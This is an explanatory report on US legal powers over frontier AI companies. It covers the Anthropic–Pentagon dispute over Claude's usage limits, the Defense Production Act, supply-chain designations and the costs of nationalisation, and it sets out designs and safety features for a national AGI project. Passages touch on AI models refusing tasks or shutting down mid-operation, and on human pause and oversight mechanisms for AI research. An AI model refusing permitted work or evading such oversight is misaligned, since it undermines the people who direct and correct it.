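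Here officials were worried about what a model had discovered, and holding back the model wouldn't have solved that. If someone finds a serious flaw in a widely used code, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another, which can take years. Publishing the flaw early helps attackers, but keeping it secret for long leaves people unknowingly using a broken code, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

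The NSA's two jobs also give it mixed motives. A secret weakness endangers American communications, but it is very useful for reading foreign ones. Academics had a similar argument with the agency in the late 1970s, when it feared their published research would help foreign governments. In 1981, a study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. That arrangement depended on there being fairly few researchers, at known universities, and it would be much harder to copy when anyone with a strong model can do the research.

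The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. This is some evidence that companies can refuse a request from the security agencies, though the two companies did part of what the NSA reportedly wanted and may have agreed to more in private.

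Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The gap between American and Chinese models lends some support to her argument. OpenAI and Anthropic can stop their own models from attacking codes, but people may soon be able to find the same weaknesses using freely downloadable models.

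## What legal powers could bring an AI company under government control?

To take over an AI company, the US government would have to rely on older powers, mostly designed for arms suppliers, steel mills and foreign enemies, because no American law was written for that purpose. By December 2026, officials had used some of these powers to restrict who could use an AI company's models, but never to make a company build something or to take one over. They came closest in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two of these powers in a single meeting.

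### Contract terms

The government's mildest power is one any big customer has, to refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Its contracts can require security clearances, secret work or regular reports. But this power can't force a company to sign, and a company with plenty of other customers can afford to lose the government's business.

At first, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute in detail, says that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting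 while those limits were in place.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said that no supplier could have a veto over the military. There is a good democratic argument for Hegseth's position, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But a promise to obey the law doesn't answer Amodei's point that the law on surveillance was out of date.

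On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

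### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of its powers matter for AI.

| Power | What it allows | What it doesn't clearly allow | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation | Moving government orders to the front of the queue, making a company accept a contract, deciding who gets scarce goods | Making a company produce something it doesn't sell | Threatened against Anthropic in 2026 |
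| Production funding | Loans, grants and advance purchases to expand supply | Making a company take the money | Authorised for circuit boards and chip packaging in 2023, with no known use for a frontier model |
| Information demands | Making companies report on their work | Stopping the work they report | Used on AI developers in 2023 |

In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information power to make companies report any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also had to report their safety-test results and how they protected the model's weights. Officials couldn't use this power to stop the training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Biden's use of the act still makes it harder for a company to argue that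 the act doesn't cover AI at all.

Priority orders are routine in defence buying. The Pentagon could use one to have its requests to Claude answered before other customers', and supporters of a national AGI programme have proposed giving the programme a priority rating. The rest of the same section gives the president much stronger powers on paper. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. A president might try to use the allocation power to assign one company's data centres to another, as officials plan to do in *AI 2027*. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but presidents have barely used the power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let them go.

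Anyone who wilfully disobeys such an order faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but its managers would have to take the prison term seriously. Congress must regularly renew the act, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only until September 2026.

### An existing product or a changed one?

Rozenshtein, a law professor who published his analysis the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, thinks the legal answer depends on what the government demands. The Pentagon could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits or ordered Anthropic to retrain the model.

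If the government only wanted the limits removed, it could argue that the product would be the same, since Claude's weights and abilities wouldn't change, only the conditions of sale. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. On that view, the order would be for something the company doesn't supply, and the act's regulations normally let a company reject such an order unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers neither argument certain to win, but thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

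Evidence from the later court case would help the government here. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and the company had no technical way to enforce them or see how the military used the model. The Pentagon would therefore have received the same model with or without the limits.

If Claude itself refused a task because of its training, changing the contract wouldn't help, and officials would have to order Anthropic to retrain it. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, because Anthropic can't update Claude as it would ordinary software and would have to train a new model to replace the old one. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts are wary when officials claim vast powers based on vague wording, and the Supreme Court had just struck down most of Trump's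 emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because the Act expressly allows compulsion, unlike the law it used against Apple. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because courts haven't settled whether a company's choices about how to train a model are protected in the way an editor's choices are.

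The act is therefore most useful when the government wants something a company already sells. In a national project, the government would mostly want new and more powerful models, and its legal position is weaker for those.

Hegseth never issued the order, but the threat may have been useful even if the order would have lost in court. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

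### Declaring a company a supply chain risk

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though departments that relied on it got six months to switch. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

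This last ban could have crippled Anthropic, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, both work for the military. But the government backed away from the ban in court, and by April it had no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower. It kept Claude out of certain Pentagon systems, including those that contractors run. A designation of this kind doesn't let officials take a model, run a company or forbid private sales.

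Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. It got nearly opposite results.

| | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Similar acts, or "manipulate" a product so that it stops working |
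| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had given it no proper chance to respond first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, wrote the only detailed justification, a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government had at first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, but the company can't reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

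The Washington court reached a different conclusion in the same dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority ruled the 2018 law doesn't require bad motives. Anthropic might not be able to alter an installed model, but it shapes every new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important military operations to fail.

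The rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The evidence that it feared sabotage is thin, since officials rarely seek a contract with a company they suspect of sabotage. The argument about new versions is stronger, because even a well-meaning supplier could train the next model with limits the military didn't want. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could avoid this by choosing another supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also declare Anthropic a threat to national security.

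The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being called a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, even though Congress's own words showed what kinds of threat it meant.

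On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had defeated one designation but was still subject to the other.

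Anthropic also still had its two limits. It told the courts that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars, but its revenue kept growing fast and it went public in November. Judge Lin's orders protected it from the widest bans for most of that time, so its success doesn't prove that a full boycott would have failed. Exclusion from military work alone puts fairly little pressure on a company with so many private customers, though it would be far more dangerous to a smaller company that depended on the Pentagon.

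### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block deals and freeze property after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The deal or property must involve some foreign interest. Biden used this law in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. A president could also try to use it to stop an American developer from serving particular foreign customers, although export controls already do something similar, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

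The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is poorly suited to taking over an American company. Freezing property under the act doesn't make the government its owner, and a president can confiscate property only from foreigners and only in narrow circumstances, such as after a foreign attack. Foreign investors own shares in some of the leading AI companies, which could give government lawyers an argument for intervening. But the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026 rested on the same act, so the justices would probably be sceptical of that argument.

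### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order a patent application kept secret if publishing it would harm national security. The inventor may not disclose the invention but can claim compensation. Thousands of these orders are in force. In 1978, the government briefly imposed one on a university researcher's encryption device.

A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act stops an inventor from disclosing an invention, but it doesn't give the government control of the inventor's company. It also depends on a patent application, so officials can do little under the act if an AI company keeps its best training methods as trade secrets. Nobody has publicly reported a secrecy order on a frontier model, though such an order would normally be secret.

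The law is much stricter about nuclear weapons. Since 1946, it has treated information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

### Seizure and the steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, less than two months after the seizure. The Court held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

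The usual test now comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress opposes it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories to end strikes.

If a president seized an AI company without a new law, a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress didn't want presidents to have that power. The original Defense Production Act let them requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. Some older seizure laws survive. One from 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, and pay for its use. It covers "articles or materials", and whether that includes an AI model is untested.

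The steel case is less useful to a company when the government just stops buying from it. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's order to all federal agencies, and this was the only claim on which Judge Lin ruled entirely against the company. She held that Anthropic hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked authority to give the order. Anthropic won its challenge to the order on free speech and fair procedure grounds instead.

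Congress could remove the obstacle by authorising a takeover. A draft AI bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in 2026 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and suggest ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The idea comes from a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Blackburn's draft wouldn't authorise officials to seize anything, but it shows that lawmakers close to the president were willing to list nationalisation as an option.

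### The duty to pay

Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the government would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually base this on the market price. The government would have to pay for more than the servers. After the Army took over a laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the owner could also claim compensation for the value of its customer routes. In 1984, the Court held that trade secrets can be property too, which would probably help a company claim compensation for its model weights and training methods.

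Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The United States spends roughly $900 billion to $1 trillion a year on its military, so buying the company at that price would cost the same as 16 or 17 months of defence spending. If the government borrowed the money at 4 per cent, the interest would be $52 billion a year. A friendly purchase could cost more, because buyers usually offer shareholders more than the market price. A 30 per cent premium would raise the price to about $1.7 trillion.

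The government would then take on Anthropic's huge computing contracts, and would have to honour them or pay to get out of them. The Constitution forbids involuntary servitude, so the government also couldn't force the researchers to stay, and many could afford to resign.

The duty to pay doesn't make seizure impossible, since owners can sue for their money afterwards and Congress has provided trillions of dollars in emergencies before. But the duty gives officials a good reason to control a company without owning it. Regulations that lower a company's value usually don't count as taking its property, so the government can often restrict a model without paying its developer.

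### What a minority stake gives the government

Buying part of a company is much cheaper. In August 2025, the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money, mostly CHIPS Act grants, that Intel was already due to receive and had expected to get without giving up shares.

The stake gave the government a share of any future profits but very little formal control. The government got no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel cheaply if the company gave up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

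The size of a stake can matter less than the rights attached to it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that let the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the sale of model weights or the location of data centres. That would give it more control over those decisions than owning 10 per cent of the ordinary shares.

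In June 2026, Trump suggested that the public might own part of the AI companies, an idea that also had support on the left. Over the following months, the Commerce Department negotiated more government stakes, but in makers of chips and quantum computers. The November plan for AI "national champions" offered companies help selling abroad. By early December, no frontier AI company was known to have given or sold the government a share.

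The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with these companies, because they receive few federal grants that officials could convert into shares. Ten per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $130 billion in November, more than three times the CHIPS Act's budget for manufacturing grants. Officials could instead ask for shares in return for something else a company needs, such as permits or a rescue in a financial crash.

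A minority stake wouldn't let the government decide what an AI company trained or when it released a model. In Anthropic's case, even a majority of the ordinary shares might not give it that control, because of the founders' special shares. Officials might still have some informal influence, since managers would know that the government could also restrict the company's exports.

Part ownership could also make the government a weaker regulator. If it owned 10 per cent of Anthropic, blocking a dangerous Anthropic model could cost taxpayers billions of dollars, and restricting a rival's model could earn them money. Rivals would have good reason to doubt that officials were treating every company alike.

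## What would a full national project look like?

In a full national project, the federal government would direct the building of the most advanced AI. It could hire private companies for the work, merge their efforts in a joint venture, or run a laboratory of its own. An official commission recommended a project in 2024, but none had begun by December 2026. Spending the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $130 billion a year. The largest technology companies already invest several times that, so the government would contribute more by pooling their resources than by adding money.

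### Private contractors working to government orders

The Pentagon hires companies to build its aircraft. It specifies what a plane must do, chooses a company and pays as the work passes agreed tests, while a programme office of officers and civil servants monitors progress and cost. An AI project could run the same way. The office would specify what the next model had to be able to do and approve the training plan, and the company's staff, with security clearances, would train it in a guarded data centre.

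Defence contracts normally let a company keep ownership of what it develops and give the government a licence to use it. The licence is broad if the government paid for the work and much narrower if the company did. AI companies pay for nearly all their own research, so the Pentagon would have to fund the training or bargain hard to get full use of a model's weights.

The company would keep selling its other products. *Situational Awareness* points to Boeing, which developed the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Boeing can sell airliners to anyone, but stealth fighters only to the government. Military and civilian AI would be harder to separate than bombers and airliners, because the same model can both plan a holiday and attack a power grid.

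Aschenbrenner admits that even this arrangement would give private companies an unusually large role for such a dangerous technology. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, whereas an AI contractor would have the finished model as soon as training ended.

Contracting counts as a national project only if the government's order covers the most advanced model. If the Pentagon buys a special version of a model the company was building anyway, the company is still in charge.

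### A joint venture

In a joint venture, the leading companies would put their best researchers and most of their chips into one new organisation. It would have a single research plan and train one leading model at a time, whereas four or five companies now train rival models. The venture would own the models' weights. A board would decide what to train and release, and the government would have some of the seats and a veto.

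The United States has tried parts of this before. In 1962, Congress created Comsat, a private satellite company. Telephone companies could own half of it, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1987, fourteen American chip makers formed Sematech, a research consortium, and the Defense Department paid about half the cost. The members didn't want to share their best manufacturing secrets, so Sematech soon concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought. AI companies would probably be just as reluctant, even though sharing secrets would be the main reason to merge them.

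ChatGPT and Claude could survive as products. The venture might license older or weaker models back to its members, which would then compete on price and service. The companies would need protection from antitrust law, and their shareholders would want to know how much of the venture each company owned. Settling the ownership shares could take months, because it would mean putting a price on every company's secrets.

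### A federal laboratory

The government could also employ the researchers itself. It would own the model weights and the data centres, and a laboratory director would answer to a cabinet secretary or the president. New models would be secret unless officials decided otherwise. Private companies might sell older models, or later build a civilian industry under licence, as happened with nuclear power.

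A national AI project could employ its researchers through contractors, as the Manhattan Project did with most of its scientists. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, at first accepted a plan to make the scientists there army officers, but leading recruits objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory for the army instead. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories still work this way, with the government owning the site and a contractor employing the staff. Using contractors would also avoid the federal pay scale, which stops at just under $200,000 a year for most civil servants, while some AI researchers earn many times that.

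| | Contractors | Joint venture | Federal laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers | The companies | The venture | The government, or an operator it hires |
| Who owns the weights | The company, with a licence for the government | The venture | The government |
| Who decides what to train | The government, for the models it orders | The board, subject to a government veto | The government |
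| Who decides on release | The company, within its contract and export law | The board, subject to a government veto | The government |
| Commercial products | Continue separately | Members sell versions the venture allows | Companies sell older or licensed models |

### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the best-known official proposal in November 2024. The Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its twelve members, from both parties, unanimously approved a report with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

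The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) suggests two specific measures:

- **Multiyear contracts:** Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company work several years ahead. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. A company with such a contract could start building a data centre before it had other customers for it.
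- **A "DX" rating:** Priority orders under the Defense Production Act normally carry a "DO" rating. A DX rating puts an order ahead of those as well as commercial ones. The Pentagon reserves it for a few programmes, such as nuclear missile submarines. The Commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

A DX rating would let the project take Nvidia's first available chips, but the rating doesn't bind the Taiwanese factories that make them.

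The proposal contains very little detail about the project itself. Tong notes in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. The Commission also didn't say who would own the weights or decide when to stop. Its two measures fit the contractor design best, since both are ways of buying from companies. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Because these descriptions set different standards, it might be unclear when the project had met its goal.

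Congress did not create the programme, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon gave AI a DX rating. The Commission also turned to other priorities. The USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) begins with a plan to bring export controls, sanctions and similar powers under one authority. The Commission also wanted a large programme in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). It covered AI again in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November. In interviews around that time, the Commission's leaders called for tighter controls on chips, which belong to a much earlier stage than a national project.

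### Several programmes at once

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered a more detailed plan in January 2025. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. It argues that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country could try different approaches at once, and if one failed, another might work.

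One of the programmes would build a large AI cluster on a military base near Washington. The army's engineers could build it quickly, and the government would have its own access to the resulting AI. The president's AI adviser would oversee the work and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop Covid vaccines. This would be close to a federal laboratory, though the memo doesn't say who would employ the researchers.

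The think tank also proposed:

- a steering committee to work for six months and report directly to the president, modelled on the defence research committee that Vannevar Bush led in 1940
- a small team of technology strategists under the vice president
- a national infrastructure bank to offer cheap loans and guarantees and to buy shares in large AGI projects
- a set of options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems.

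It leaves open the hardest question, which is what roles the state and private companies should play. Near the end of a long list, under the heading "The Nationalization Issue", it recommends only that the government "clarify" those roles.

Parallel programmes would divide the chips, which is a serious drawback if success depends on having the largest training run. But they would preserve some competition, unlike a single joint venture. Operation Warp Speed is an encouraging precedent, since it backed several vaccines made with different methods. However, the government wanted as many working vaccines as it could get, whereas each additional AGI programme would create another set of weights for spies to steal.

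The administration took up parts of the plan. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres called for loans and guarantees, and later that year the Air Force offered developers land at five of its bases, though the data centres there would be private. No parallel AGI programmes followed, and no general was publicly in charge of one.

### Does the Genesis Mission count?

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a national project. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform that researchers and AI agents can use to test ideas and run experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine.

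The order provided no new money. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. In February 2026, it published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges, and in March it offered another $293 million for research on them. Together, the two sums are about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invest in seven hours. The order had set an August deadline for showing that the platform could work on at least one challenge.

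The mission doesn't meet the definition, because the government is using AI for science and doesn't direct the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what to train and when to release it. The mission could become the base for a national project, since the Energy Department has secure sites, staff with clearances and long experience running secret research. But officials would first have to give it a different goal and a far larger budget.

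The Super Intelligence Force fails the test more clearly. It has no known laboratory or chips of its own and doesn't set anyone's training plans. It could still recommend a national project in its review of the government's role, and some of its leaders, such as the director of national intelligence, would probably help run one.

### How much would it cost?

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year, and NASA cost about 0.8 per cent at the height of the Apollo moon programme, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), a study for Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner puts Apollo at only 0.4 per cent, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The figures probably differ partly because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending, while Aschenbrenner counts only Apollo.

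American output in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, which gives these figures:

| | Share of output | In 2026 money | Four companies' 2026 investment, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion | 5.7 times |
| All of NASA, Apollo peak | 0.8% | $256 billion | 2.9 times |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | About 2.3% | About $730 billion | – |

The companies' figure covers worldwide spending, including on things other than AI, so the true multiples are smaller. Even if only half of the money were spent on AI in the United States, that half would still be nearly three times the Manhattan Project's share.

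The government had to pay for the atomic bomb in the 1940s because no company would have. But AI companies have already raised the money, and a federal programme of $128 billion would add less than a fifth to what the four largest investors spend. To outspend them, Congress would need to provide far more than it did for the bomb or the moon landing. The government could do more by deciding how the companies use their chips.

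### How large a model could it train?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 500 times as many as in the largest run known at the time.

The first starts from the budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, which was NASA's peak share of output in 2025 money.
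2. It spends 80 per cent of this on computing hardware.
3. A dollar buys 22 billion calculations a second at first, the rate for Nvidia's H100, and 30 per cent more each year.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, using a number format that doubles the speed.

Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. The second method starts from Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend and the project took over nearly all the AI chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which could do about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. The headline estimate lies between the two results.

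Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* expected runs of about this size to be possible by 2030 without a national project. Berg and Ho think a project would bring them forward by about two years, and that pooling the chips alone would save roughly one year. The largest single developer had only a fifth to a quarter of the computing power a merged project would have.

They considered electricity manageable. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply 8.8 gigawatts. The 7.4 figure looks too low because they seem to have assumed that a chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed uses only 40 per cent of its full power. Chips in a training run normally use much more than that. The real need could be twice as high, which would exceed the planned gas capacity.

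Berg and Ho raise other doubts themselves. Developers usually run a series of smaller tests before a very large run, and money can't speed these up much. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start the project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so many chips at once would raise their price.

The date has also become unrealistic, since nobody had started such a project by December 2026. The four companies' investment that year was about three times the annual budget in the estimate, so private developers may reach that scale sooner than Epoch AI expected. The government's own machines are far smaller. The largest the Energy Department has announced, Solstice in Illinois, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing power in Berg and Ho's project.

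### Safety rules for a centralised project

None of the official proposals explains how a project would avoid building something it couldn't control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed answer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. It lists three priorities (though its abstract mentions four). The project should keep measuring how hard it is to make very capable AI do what people intend. It should stay able to stop racing if the evidence turns bad. And it should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how rival countries might react.

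Seven features would put these priorities into practice:

1. **Fast reporting:** Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a danger list. Urgent warnings go straight to the top. The model for this is a government alert system called CRITIC, which cut the time for vital intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Staff can also dispute a decision formally, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
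2. **Pauses:** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer halts need approval from more and more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
3. **A board with legal power:** Congress sets up a civilian board of technical experts, which must approve each larger training run and each important use of a new model inside the project.
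4. **Audit and risk estimates:** One team checks whether the safety measures work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at every step.
5. **A geopolitics division:** A separate office follows China's progress and plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **A verification project:** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
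7. **A plan for automated research:** The board limits how much authority AI researchers get and how far they may speed up the work.

The technical team would have to show the board that going ahead was safe at four points: before training begins, after the first phase of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to new systems. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which critics have to show that a model is dangerous.

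Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly separates the geopolitics division from the builders, because a team that wants to build faster has a motive to exaggerate how close its rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought they had taken excessive risks because they overestimated Germany's progress.

The last feature would be the hardest to follow. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. Anthropic's research had already roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, so this kind of limit would affect a project from the start.

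Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that a model much more capable than today's is safe. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Pausing would conflict with the Commission's goal of "racing to" AGI. A president who had started the project to beat China would face great pressure to overrule the board, or to replace its members if the law allowed. The rules would work best under a government that had decided in advance that it was willing to let another country build AGI first.

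### The staff could leave

A government can take over data centres and copy weights, but much of the knowledge needed to build the next model is in people's heads. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI company, writes that there is no fixed recipe for a leading model. Training runs fail for unclear reasons, and success depends on the judgement of a few specialists who have worked together for years. Many of these specialists are already rich, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so they can easily leave.

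Meta's experience shows how hard it is to buy this knowledge. It hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its index of model ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's best public model. Meta also had a stronger version that the score didn't cover.

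In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Nobody goes on strike, but people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, the company struggles to pay for its computing, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. Secret work then divides the staff into those with clearances and those without, until Claude's development moves "at the speed of Lockheed Martin". The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer a leader.

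Aschenbrenner names Lockheed Martin as one of the models for the project. He expects the researchers to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and to see the work as a duty. There is some precedent for this, since many of the world's best physicists moved to a remote mesa in New Mexico during the Second World War. But they feared a German atomic bomb, while the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted help to slow down. Many of those employees might refuse to join a race but agree to work on a cautious project.

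The problem also depends on the project's design. If the government used contractors, people could keep their employer, colleagues and shares. A joint venture would break up teams and mix former rivals. A federal laboratory would demand more of its staff than either of these, and would probably pay them less.

The main reply, which jhallard also makes, is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be much easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, because the government can replace executives, sue them or put its own people on the board. The government might therefore get what it wants by waiting for research to be automated, although jhallard doubts that politicians would be so patient.

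METR's findings suggest that this point had not arrived by late 2026, so a government that took over a leading company then would still have needed most of the company's best researchers to stay.

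## Would a national project be safer than private development?

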